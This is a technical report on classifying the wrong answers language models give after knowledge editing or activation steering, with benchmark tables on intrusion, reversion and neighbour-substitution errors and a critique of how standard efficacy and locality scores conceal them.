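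When a name spans several tokens, the probability of its first token is not the probability of the name, since "Steve" could begin Steve Jobs, Steve Ballmer or Steve Wozniak. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens introduces a different bias, because "Jobs" is likely after "Steve" regardless of the question. The fairest way to compare two names is by their probabilities at the first token where they differ.

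### Every category applied to one edit

The table applies the classification to the Microsoft edit. The questions about Amazon, the college and the founding date come from Zhang and colleagues, as does the answer "Steve Jobs" to the college question. The other wrong answers are made up as examples, so they have no probabilities.

| Question | Expected answer | Wrong answer | Category | Fits the question? |
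|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | Bill Gates | Reversion | Yes |
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College | Harvard | Reversion | Yes |
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College | Steve Jobs | Intrusion | No |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs | Intrusion | Yes |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | Steve Jobs | Intrusion | No |
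| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Larry Page | Neighbour substitution | Yes |
| Who founded Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | Steve Ballmer (a former chief executive) | Wrong-attribute error | Yes |
| Who founded Microsoft? | Steve Jobs | Windows | Wrong-attribute error | No |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Mozart | Unrelated entity | Yes |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | Mount Everest | Unrelated entity | No |
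| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos Jeff Bezos Jeff Bezos | Repetition | Not a substitution |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | I can't answer that. | Refusal or no answer | Not a substitution |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Amaz of of the found | Broken text | Not a substitution |

### Failures that are not substitutions

Models can repeat themselves after either editing or steering. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows an edited model that correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) describes a steered model that wrote the same sentence about a dozen times. A repeated wrong name needs two labels, one for the source of the name and one for the repetition.

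Refusals should be counted separately because a refusal contains no false statement and so can make a model look more accurate. According to *IDEEA* (2026), one steering method increased the share of truthful answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but refusals rose to 31 per cent of all its answers.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) labels both empty answers and gibberish as signs of excessive steering. Separating them is safer, because in aphasia silence seems largely independent of spoken errors. An invented name such as "Steve Gates" belongs with broken text, even though it reads fluently, because it names no real entity. Such a name resembles the nonword errors in the naming test.

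### Settling the hard cases

After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, "Bill Gates" is still the true answer to who founded the company, but it counts as wrong. The expected answer should follow the edit wherever the edit determines it, so the answer to where Microsoft's founder went to college becomes Reed College. It stays the same for questions the edit should not affect, such as who founded Amazon. Some questions have no definite answer after the edit, such as who Microsoft's first chief executive was, and a fair test leaves them out.

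A separate note should record whether each wrong answer is true in the world, because that depends on the purpose of the edit. On QAEdit, a benchmark they built, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested only edits to answers that the model had got wrong, so a reversion restored a mistake. After a counterfactual edit like the Microsoft one, a reversion gives the true answer. Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, is also a true answer that counts as wrong after the edit. He was not the model's original answer, so naming him is a neighbour substitution, marked as true.

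Some answers fit two categories. If the edited model says that Steve Jobs founded Amazon, Jobs is both the edit target and the founder of another technology company. Yang, Guan and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026). They followed the naming test and put words related in both meaning and sound into a mixed category. For edited models, the scorer can compare the answer first with the edit, then with other facts about the subject, and then with correct answers for other subjects. The first match gives the main category, and the scorer notes any others.

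This order favours intrusion, so it needs a check. The researcher can repeat the edit with a different target, such as Coco Chanel. If the model then answers that Coco Chanel founded Amazon, the wrong name follows the edit and "intrusion" is right. If it still answers Steve Jobs, that name is only a neighbour of the correct answer, Bezos. The same check helps when the model gives "Steve Jobs" as the founding date of Microsoft. That could also be a wrong-attribute error, since the edit has made Jobs an attribute of Microsoft, so the researcher should also put the question to the unedited model. If it answers "Bill Gates", the model already gave the founder in place of the date before the edit.

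A model may also give two answers in succession. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes edited models that first produce the new answer and later return to the old one. As in the naming test, the first complete answer determines the category, but any later return to the old answer should also be recorded.

#### Chance and the unmodified model

Related answers can arise by chance. If every question in a test is about the founder of an American technology company, almost any name the model associates with such companies will be related to the right answer. The chance rate can be estimated by shuffling the wrong answers among the questions and scoring them again. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong answers are related to the right answer, and an average of 25 are related after shuffling. Chance then accounts for 25 of the 60, and only the other 35 need an explanation. A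 test on a narrow topic will have a high chance rate, so raw percentages from different tests are hard to compare.

The unmodified model also makes mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from each of two standard editing benchmarks. Its answers matched the official ones on only 33 per cent of questions from one benchmark and 51 per cent from the other. Without testing the model before the edit, an evaluator could blame the edit for hundreds of errors that were already there. Yang, Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the 17 of 175 pictures that their undamaged model could not name.

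The unmodified model should be tested on the same prompts. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests puts the new fact before an unrelated question, as in "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?" With these prompts, unedited GPT-J already gave the edit target an average probability of 4.6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when the prompt contained only the question. A ROME edit raised the 4.6 per cent by about 21.5 percentage points, to 26.1 per cent.

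Comparing answers question by question is better than subtracting error totals. An answer that goes from right to wrong is evidence about the intervention, but the same wrong answer before and after is not. Changes from one wrong answer to another should be counted separately, because the intervention changed the answer but didn't cause the original error.

### A weakened signal or a strengthened competitor

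The same wrong answer can have two different causes. The intervention may have reduced the support for the right answer, so that the runner-up wins, or it may have increased the support for a competitor while the right answer kept all of its own. Ruscio and Thompson express the balance as a margin in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026):

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

where $z_a$ is the model's score for the first token of the right answer, before the softmax, and $z_b$ is its score for the strongest alternative. When $M$ is negative, the alternative wins. A fall in $z_a$ and an equal rise in $z_b$ reduce $M$ by the same amount.

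A made-up example with three candidates for the founder of Amazon shows how to tell the two causes apart. Each cell gives the score, then the probability.

| | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs | Larry Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 8 (93.6%) | 5 (4.7%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Weakened signal | 4 (21.2%) | 5 (57.6%) | 4 (21.2%) |
| Strengthened competitor | 8 (26.8%) | 9 (72.7%) | 4 (0.5%) |

In both of the lower rows, the model answers "Steve Jobs" with a margin of −1. The odds of Jobs against Bezos are therefore the same, so comparing those two names cannot distinguish the causes. Page's probability can, because it rises from 1.7 to 21.2 per cent when the signal for Bezos weakens and falls to 0.5 per cent when the signal for Jobs strengthens. It is therefore useful to record the probabilities of a few names unrelated to the edit. This method assumes that the intervention did not affect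 those names, so it works best with several of them.

The two causes should also produce different patterns of wrong answers across many questions. When the right answer's signal is weakened, the model gives whichever name it already ranked second, so the wrong answers should vary with the question and be mostly neighbour substitutions. A strengthened competitor should recur across questions, even where it does not fit. ROME optimises the edit target's probability, so intrusions after a ROME edit probably come from a strengthened competitor. Steering can have either effect, depending on whether the vector pushes towards a wrong answer or away from the right one.

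Ruscio and Thompson tested which change would be enough to repair the errors of unmodified models. They gave eight models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each. For every failure, they raised the support for the right answer in the model's final internal state to the median level among the model's successes. The right answer's first token then became the top prediction in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. Reducing support for the strongest alternative to its usual level did so in only 3 to 8 per cent, and a random change of the same size as the first change did so in less than 1 per cent.

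These results suggest that ordinary factual errors mostly involve too little support for the right answer. In five other models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same change repaired between 47 and 85 per cent of failures. But the researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and the fact that adding support is enough does not explain why support was low. Correcting the first token also often failed to produce a correct answer. With the change in place, the eight models gave fully correct answers to only 31 to 38 per cent of the questions they had failed. The experiment did not include edited or steered models, where the balance between the two causes may differ.

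### How published schemes divide the errors

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme for edited models. It compares editing with unlearning, which trains a model to drop a fact, and sorts the failures on open-ended questions into six modes. The examples in the table follow an update that changes the date of the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955.

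| Failure mode | Editing | Unlearning | Example | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting | 20% | 35% | The model still says 1953 | Reversion, or an edit that never worked |
| Over-spreading | 35% | 15% | The date of RNA's discovery changes too | Intrusion or neighbour substitution |
| Conflict emergence | 30% | 12% | The model gives both 1953 and 1955 | Reversion on some prompts |
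| Knowledge drift | 18% | 10% | New errors about cell structure | Any |
| Instruction-following drop | 22% | 18% | The model can't explain DNA replication step by step | Not a substitution |
| Hallucination increase | 5% | 4% | The model invents a molecule called "X-DNA" | Invented name |

The percentages for editing add up to 130, so they cannot be shares of a single total. Some failures probably count under more than one mode. The modes also require different amounts of evidence. Under-forgetting can show in a single answer, but detecting a conflict takes at least two answers, and detecting a drop in instruction-following takes a whole test.

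Over-spreading combines errors that the present classification separates. If the date for RNA becomes 1955, the new value has intruded. If it becomes 1962, something else has gone wrong. Luo and colleagues define a measure of over-spreading, the Collateral Change Ratio, as

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of related questions, $p_{\theta}$ and $p_{\theta'}$ are the model's predictions before and after the change, and $d$ is the distance between them. A companion measure, Residual Retention, is the share of related questions on which the model keeps its old answer. The first shows how far the predictions moved, but not towards which answer. In practice, Luo and colleagues estimated over-spreading after an edit as 1 minus the accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning, which treats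 all wrong answers alike.

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions among reversions. It studies models that look at an image and write out their reasoning before they answer. One edit was meant to make a model identify a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its written reasoning, the model identified the library correctly and rejected the edit, a failure the paper calls cognitive dissonance. In shallow internalisation, the edit works for the original question but fails when the question or the photograph changes. Both failures can end in a reversion, and the final answer alone is not enough to tell them apart. In the third failure, structural collapse, the model loses the format it should use for its reasoning. After fine-tuning, none of the answers kept that format, but only 27.5 per cent were loops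 or garbled text, so a lost format is not enough reason to classify an answer as broken.

Classifications of errors in steered or damaged models rarely distinguish one wrong entity from another. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) sorts 47 steered rewrites of biased statements into five failure modes, including four cases of unstable output from excessive steering and two of repetition. Because the task was rewriting, the model had no fact to get wrong. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switches off attention heads and classifies the resulting failures as loss of coherence, failure to retrieve, or other, so the wrong answers "Larry Page" and "Mozart" would both count as failures to retrieve.

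### Why standard scores hide the type of error

Editing research usually reports efficacy, which is success on the edited fact, and locality, which is the preservation of other facts. In the original definitions of Meng and colleagues, both scores compare only two answers. An edit is effective if

$$P(\text{Steve Jobs}) > P(\text{Bill Gates})$$

after "Microsoft was founded by". The model passes even if its most probable answer is Mozart. For locality, the test uses other subjects that share the original answer, such as TerraPower, an energy company that Gates helped to found, and requires the opposite inequality. A strong enough intrusion would fail this test, but a neighbour substitution such as "Larry Page" passes as long as Gates stays ahead of Jobs.

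Liu and colleagues measured how much this comparison misses. After they made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, the locality score fell slightly, from 89.3 to 87.7 per cent, but the most probable next token was unchanged on only 76.8 per cent of the locality questions. Some of the changes may be harmless, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the score doesn't show which ones are. A model can also pass the test without the right knowledge. The unedited model passed on 81 per cent of the questions where its own answer disagreed with the benchmark.

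Tests of reversion can have the same weakness. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) tries to undo edits by removing some of a model's weights. It counts a reversal when the original answer becomes more probable than the edit target, but a third answer could still be more probable than both. It therefore also reports how often the model's top prediction matches the unedited model's. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) instead changed the locality prompts, placing the edited statement before each one to reveal side effects that the plain prompts miss.

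Other scoring methods hide errors by restricting what the model can write. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so a model that would have begun with "Bill" still gets credit for producing "Jobs" after "Steve". Many evaluations also cut the answer off at the length of the expected one. When Yang, Sun and colleagues let edited Llama 3 models stop on their own, the success rate for ROME fell from 95 to 48 per cent. The extra text contained repetition, irrelevant remarks and false statements. One model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

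*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a stricter rule that requires the output, up to 50 tokens long, to contain the new answer and omit the old one. This catches outputs that revert to the old answer late, but it would also reject "Steve Jobs, not Bill Gates, founded Microsoft", even though that sentence follows the edit.

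## Question tests on edited models

After changing one fact in a model, a researcher can test the edit with two kinds of related questions. Some keep the edited subject but ask about a different relation, and others keep the relation but name a different subject. If the edit target appears as a wrong answer far more often for one kind, the edit has probably tied it to what those questions share, either the subject or the relation.

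### Subject or relation

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, EVOKE, to make this comparison. They ran it in 2024 on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, so its figures are now history, but later work has kept the design. EVOKE checks that the edit worked, using the original wording and a paraphrase, and then sets four "overfit" tasks on which the edit target is always wrong. These are the examples for the edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft:

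| Task | Example | What the question shares with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | The subject |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | The relation |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Both, as a step towards another answer |
| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | The relation, with the whole new fact placed in front |

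Besides the average probabilities of the edit target, the right answer and the original answer, EVOKE has two measures that compare answers. The Editing Overfit Score is

$$\text{EOS} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[P(a_q \mid q) > P(o_* \mid q)\big]$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions, $a_q$ is the right answer to question $q$, $o_*$ is the edit target, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, a higher score means less overfitting. The Answer Modify Score puts the original answer in place of $o_*$. A low Editing Overfit Score therefore points to intrusions, and a low Answer Modify Score to reversions.

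The next table gives the average probability, in per cent, that GPT-J assigned to the edit target on the two tasks that separate subject from relation. The last column gives the share of paraphrased questions on which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original.

| Method | Other questions about the same subject | Same question about other subjects | Edit holds under paraphrase |
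|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.63 | 0.31 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 54.15 | 2.51 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 33.45 | 0.95 | 95.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.5 | 56.46 | 97.7 |
| MEND | 12.09 | 13.33 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0.93 | 1.40 | 45.4 |

ROME seems to have tied Microsoft to "Steve Jobs" and hardly at all to the idea of founding a company, as expected, since its key represents the subject. Plain fine-tuning has no such key. It adjusts the weights until the whole prompt leads to the new answer, so both the subject and the relation end up triggering that answer. The relation was the stronger trigger in GPT-J, and the difference was clearer in the smaller GPT-2 XL. There, fine-tuning raised the edit target to 2.8 per cent on questions about the same subject and 12 per cent on questions about other subjects, compared with 35.4 and 1.0 per cent for ROME.

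MEND and fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes caused far fewer intrusions, but only because their edits often failed. GPT-J still preferred the original answer on about half of the paraphrased questions. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit, the edits worked more often and the intrusions returned.

ROME's intrusions are often the wrong kind of answer, because other questions about the same subject tend to ask for a date, a place or something else the edit target cannot be. In *REACT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Dončić to the Lakers. When asked who he plays with, an overfitted model favours "Lakers" over any teammate's name.

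An average probability may not show how the errors are spread across questions. After ROME, the edit target was more probable than the right answer on about 93 per cent of the questions about the same subject. After fine-tuning, this was true of no more than 38.5 per cent of them, yet the edit target's average probability was 37.5 per cent. Unless one of these two figures is a misprint, the fine-tuned model must have given the edit target a probability close to one on a minority of questions and close to zero on the rest.

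### Newer models and methods

Like GPT-J, newer models make substitution errors more often when a question is about the edited subject. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT on recent Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and counted how often the edit target was more probable than the right answer. This happened on 70 to 75 per cent of other questions about the same subject, and on 18 to 21 per cent of questions that kept the relation and changed the subject. Editing may explain little of the lower range. Unedited GPT-J already gave the edit target a higher probability than the right answer on about 16 per cent of EVOKE's questions about other subjects, because it had not learned the right answer well.

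Reliance on the subject also causes problems when a model is edited more than once. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that successive edits to different facts about one subject interfere with each other.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce intrusions by giving MEMIT several paraphrases of the new fact. Intrusions got slightly worse, presumably because every paraphrase still led from Microsoft to Steve Jobs. Adding other facts about the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, helped on all four overfit tasks, as one would expect if the edit had lacked evidence about when the new answer does not apply.

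Their remedy, Learn the Inference, uses as a guide an unedited model that reads the new fact in its prompt and then answers the question. While ROME searches for its new value, extra terms in the loss keep both the subject's state in a later layer and the final probabilities close to the guide's. In GPT-J, this cut the edit target's average probability on other questions about the same subject from 54.2 to 10.2 per cent, which is still about 16 times its level before editing. The edit held on 96 per cent of paraphrases.

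Zhong and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and, much as in steering, add a direction to the model's hidden states, but only when a classifier judges the edit relevant. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced overfitting on nearly all of EVOKE's measures. Its success suggests that many intrusions occur because ordinary edits have no such check for relevance.

Facts about other subjects do not always survive editing, however. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, made 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in batches of 100, then asked for facts about neighbouring subjects that the model had known beforehand. The model still gave 28.2 per cent of them after editing with MEMIT, 31.0 per cent with AlphaEdit and 74.2 per cent with their own method.

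The method, SUIT, is based on the observation that every key has a part shared by many entities, perhaps because they are all proper nouns. An edit attached to this shared part will also affect other subjects. Park and colleagues estimated the shared part from the keys of 10,000 entities and subtracted it from the key they used for the edit. They also limited the change in value to two directions, one that mainly promotes the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the shared part of the key accounted for 68 per cent of the effect of MEMIT's weight change (measured by squared length), 81 per cent of AlphaEdit's and 2 per cent of SUIT's.

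These losses are compatible with the 0.95 per cent in the GPT-J table because the two tests measure different things. EVOKE measures the probability of one name, the edit target. Park and colleagues count every known fact that the model no longer gives, whatever it outputs instead, and their edits also accumulate. Neighbour substitutions, intrusions from any of the 1,000 edits, or broken text could have replaced the lost facts.

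### Questions that need two facts

A question such as "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" requires the model to find the founder and then the university. In EVOKE, editing GPT-J with ROME raised the average probability of the right answer to such questions from 5.2 to 18.0 per cent and lowered that of the original answer from 12.6 to 3.7 per cent, so the model sometimes carried the new fact into the second step. But the average probability of the edit target, a wrong answer to these questions, rose from 0.27 to 41 per cent, which made intrusions a much bigger problem than reversions.

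In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where these intrusions come from by using ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. In one example, the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, so the answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" should change from the United Arab Emirates to France. The prompt contained worked examples that encouraged the model to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

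He and colleagues tested whether "Eiffel Tower" was blocking "France" by counting correct answers before and after removing the answer to the first step from the model's options. With the edit at layer 5, correct answers rose from 85 to 121, so the first-step answer had blocked 30 per cent of the correct answers the model could otherwise have given. The share was 39 per cent for edits at layer 10 and 27 per cent at layer 15, against 3 per cent in the unedited model. In these cases the correct answer ranked first once its competitor was removed, which is good evidence that the edits strengthened the competitor rather than weakened the signal for the correct answer.

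Intrusion explains only some of the failures. To answer a two-step question, a model usually has to find the first answer in its lower layers so that its higher layers can look up the second. Edits to the fact needed for the second step therefore worked better in later layers, where accuracy on two-step questions reached 10 per cent at layer 20, up from 3.9 per cent at layer 5, even though later edits were less robust to rewording. The subject's key changes more with the wording in later layers, so an edit stored under the key from one prompt is harder to retrieve with a reworded prompt. The cosine similarity between keys from an original prompt and a reworded one, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.8 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 25.

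Since nobody knows in advance which step a fact will serve, He and colleagues wrote it into six layers at once. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1 per cent with a single edit at layer 5 to 31.6 per cent. But the extra copies also made the intruding name a stronger competitor. It now blocked 56 per cent of the answers that were otherwise right, and on another benchmark the share of neighbouring facts that passed the usual comparison with the edit target fell from 76 to 17 per cent.

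He and colleagues also looked at the edited facts themselves and found that in 46 per cent of cases the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after the edit. They take this as a sign that ROME adds a stronger signal without erasing the old one. The number alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten most probable tokens after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" will include several common languages whether or not the model still associates her with French. It would help to know how often the same answer ranks that high for subjects it was never true of.

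A model that loses an edit does not always return to the original fact, though one might expect it to if that fact were still intact underneath. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes cases where further training on other material removed some edits, and the model often gave a more common word of the same kind as the original answer. In one example, the model answered "Paris" before the edit, "Philadelphia" after it, and "London" once the edit was lost, which this report classifies as a neighbour substitution. These examples are hand-picked and come without rates, and the further training may have damaged the old fact as well as the new one.

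### A picture with a new name

Vision-language models let researchers ask more precisely what an edit changes. Such a model has a vision encoder that turns a picture into vectors, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can take in, and the language model itself. Editing usually aims to change whom or what the model recognises in one picture. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an edit makes the model identify a picture of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. But when a researcher then asks the model "What is the full name of Biden?" without a picture, it answers "Trump".

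Wu and colleagues named this failure Entity Identity Confusion and built a benchmark of 1,545 edits, EC-Bench, to measure it. On LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the confusion score was 26.1 per cent before editing, 99.1 per cent after fine-tuning and 97.2 per cent after MEND. Qwen-VL's score rose from 24.7 per cent to 88.2 per cent after fine-tuning and 68.8 per cent after MEND.

EC-Bench uses teacher forcing and scores each token of the new name separately, so a model can score points for completing a name it would never have begun. The unedited model's score therefore doesn't mean that it called Biden "Trump" a quarter of the time. For example, one edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford. A model that starts its answer with "County" already earns part of the score, and the ending is easy to predict after "County Water". Under the same scoring, unedited LLaVA got 32.4 per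 cent for naming the new entity from the picture, although nothing had yet connected the two. This matters less for high scores. A score of 99 per cent leaves little room for errors on the first token, so the edited model must nearly always have predicted the start of the new name without help.

Two further tests check whom the model identifies in the picture. One edit, for example, relabels a picture of the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten. In the test of the old identity, the model is given the picture and must choose which role the man is best known for, one of Webb's or one of Cotten's. LLaVA chose the old identity's answer 92.2 per cent of the time before editing, 92.1 per cent after MEND and 72.3 per cent after fine-tuning. The test of the new identity uses an open question about the new person, such as where he died. Scores on this test fell from 40.4 per cent before editing to 38.8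 per cent after MEND and 33.7 per cent after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises the old person and has only learned to give him another name.

In the test of the old identity, the old answer is always option A, so a model that tends to choose A would score well even if the edit had erased that identity. Swapping the options would show whether this bias affects the score. The bias can't explain every result, since some edits brought the score well below half, but the figure of 92 per cent may overstate how well the old identity survives. Huang and colleagues provide independent support for its survival from models that reason in writing. One edited model's reasoning contained an explicit rejection of the new fact, based on the picture.

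#### Editing the vision side

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned only the vision side of each model. The confusion score stayed at its unedited value, 26.1 per cent in LLaVA, because a question without a picture never passes through the vision encoder or the projector, and the language model's weights had not changed. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the edit was precise. When Wu and colleagues showed this version of LLaVA other pictures, its predictions matched those of the unedited model only 18.8 per cent of the time.

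Edits inside the language model are more informative, because they could either cause the confusion or avoid it. Fine-tuning layer 5 of LLaVA changed the name it gave for the picture almost perfectly, with a confusion score of 45.1 per cent. Fine-tuning layer 31 changed the name equally well, but the confusion score was 99.1 per cent. Moving MEND from layers 29–31 to layers 15–17 lowered its score from 97.2 to 59.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain this by the order of processing. In the lower layers the model is still identifying the person in the picture, so an edit can change the result. By the higher layers it has already identified Biden, so an edit can produce "Trump" only by changing what follows from Biden, with or without a picture.

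It is not known whether the model has merged two people or whether a late layer only replaces one name with another in the output. The text-only questions in EC-Bench are about who someone is, and both explanations predict the same answer. A text-only question about where Biden was born would distinguish them, since a model that only replaces the name should still answer with Biden's birthplace.

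### The charge that edits are shortcuts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* uses failures like these to raise a general objection to model editing. Editing methods search for the smallest change that makes a model produce a chosen word. Adversarial attacks similarly make tiny changes to an input to force a chosen output, and they succeed without regard to meaning. An edit might likewise work by a shortcut from "Danielle Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the words about her mother tongue.

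The paper tests this with negation. It applies nine editing methods to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), making 2,000 edits on each of four datasets. Some edits used the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and others used "is not English". The test prompts ended in either "is" or "is not". The table shows how often Llama 3, edited with MEMIT, produced the edit target. In the two middle columns, only one of the edit and the test prompt is negated, so the target should be rare.

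| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 97.8% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 94.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 95.6% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 73.7% |

On three of the datasets, the word "not" made little difference. Learn the Inference had helped considerably with other questions about the same subject, but it barely helped here, lowering the rate on Multi-CounterFact from 69.4 per cent to 66.9.

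The paper's own results do not support its claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the edit target after "is not" in only 4 to 8 per cent of cases, whichever method had edited it. Edits were already less successful on that dataset, but the difference between a success rate of 77.5 per cent and 6.2 per cent is large, and "not" must have affected the model's output to produce it. The paper also acknowledges that a negated prompt has no single right answer. Many languages, though not English, could truthfully follow "is not". An unedited model may also complete "is not" with the fact it holds. Cases explained by that habit would have to be subtracted from the totals before the rest could count as evidence against editing.

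The design of the editing methods explains much of the result for edits made with "is not". The methods take their key from the subject's last token, which the model processes before "is" or "is not", so the key cannot depend on which one follows. Only the later layers could distinguish the two, and the edit does not train them to do so.

In the paper's other test, the model judges whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. Qwen2.5, edited with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, produced the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time but judged the statement true only 37.3 per cent of the time. On Wiki-CounterFact the figures were 58 and 13.6 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so scores this low suggest that the model was rejecting the new fact, unless it tends to answer "false" in general. The edit therefore affects answers after "is not", where it should not, but often fails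 to affect true-or-false judgements, where it should. Both errors make sense if the edit mainly raises the probability of a word. "English" becomes a likely continuation after the actor's name, but "true" does not become a more likely judgement.

#### Replies to the charge

*ACE* (2025) presents an editing method for questions that need several facts and argues that its edits work through the intermediate answer. In one chain, the new fact leads to "basketball", which leads to its country of origin, "USA". Blocking the last part of the edit left the internal activity for "basketball" unaffected but reduced the activity behind the final answer by more than 40 per cent. This shows that the model represents the intermediate answer, but not that the final answer depends on it, since an edit that injected "USA" directly at the end would give the same two results. A better test would be to block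 "basketball" and check whether "USA" still appears.

Ye and colleagues offer the more important reply. They accept that MEMIT ties the new answer to the subject, and they give a reason why such failures are so common. The text of an edit specifies the model's answer to only one prompt, and countless versions of the model would give that answer but differ on every other question. Which version results depends on factors such as the choice of layer and how the optimisation runs, and researchers understand these effects poorly. With Learn the Inference, Ye and colleagues outperformed MEMIT by changing only a few such settings.

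But they also found that the same methods look much better when people use recent models as ordinary chatbots. When the edited models could write freely in response to a complex question, they often reasoned correctly with the new fact, and more capable models did so more often. Most benchmarks instead require the answer as the immediate continuation of a long phrase, and He and colleagues deliberately discouraged written reasoning. A chatbot can first write that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft and then work out where Jobs studied. The second step concerns Jobs, whose key should not trigger the edit, so the intrusion is less likely.

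This answers the complaint about two-step questions better than the complaint about other questions on the same subject. The edit target won 70 to 75 per cent of the time on questions like "When was Microsoft founded?", which have no intermediate step to write down.

Training a model to reason also does not guarantee that it will use an edit better. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 with a reasoning model of the same size, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On a dataset about events, ROME raised the score for applying the new knowledge to related questions from 7.1 to 17.4 in Llama 3.1, but only from 9.0 to 12.9 in the reasoning model. Scores for knowledge that should have stayed the same fell by more than half in both models.

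Longer answers also give an edited model more chances to contradict the edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a second language model to check each response for what it calls epistemic dissonance, in which the edited model states the new fact as true, then contradicts it and never returns to it. A response does not count if it wavers but settles on the new fact, or if it mentions the new fact only to explain why it is wrong.

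## Question tests on steered models

Unlike a ROME edit, which is triggered by its subject, ordinary steering has no trigger, so a vector left on affects every question. Which answers change first depends on how much the vector shifts the answers' scores and how far the right answer led before steering.

### How hard a vector has to push

Suppose the researcher adds the vector just before the output layer, and ignore normalisation for the moment. The output layer holds one row of numbers, $u_i$, for each token $i$, and multiplies it by the state $h$ to give that token's score, $z_i$. With steering, the score becomes

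$$z_i' = u_i\cdot(h+\alpha v) = z_i+\alpha\,(u_i\cdot v)$$

The added term contains nothing about the question. If a vector for Rome raises the score of "Rome" by 2, it does so for questions about the Eiffel Tower and questions about Shakespeare alike. With only two answers in contention, the softmax gives the promoted answer the probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{M-\alpha b}}$$

where $M$ is the right answer's lead before steering and $b$ is how much the vector, at $\alpha=1$, raises the promoted answer relative to the right one.

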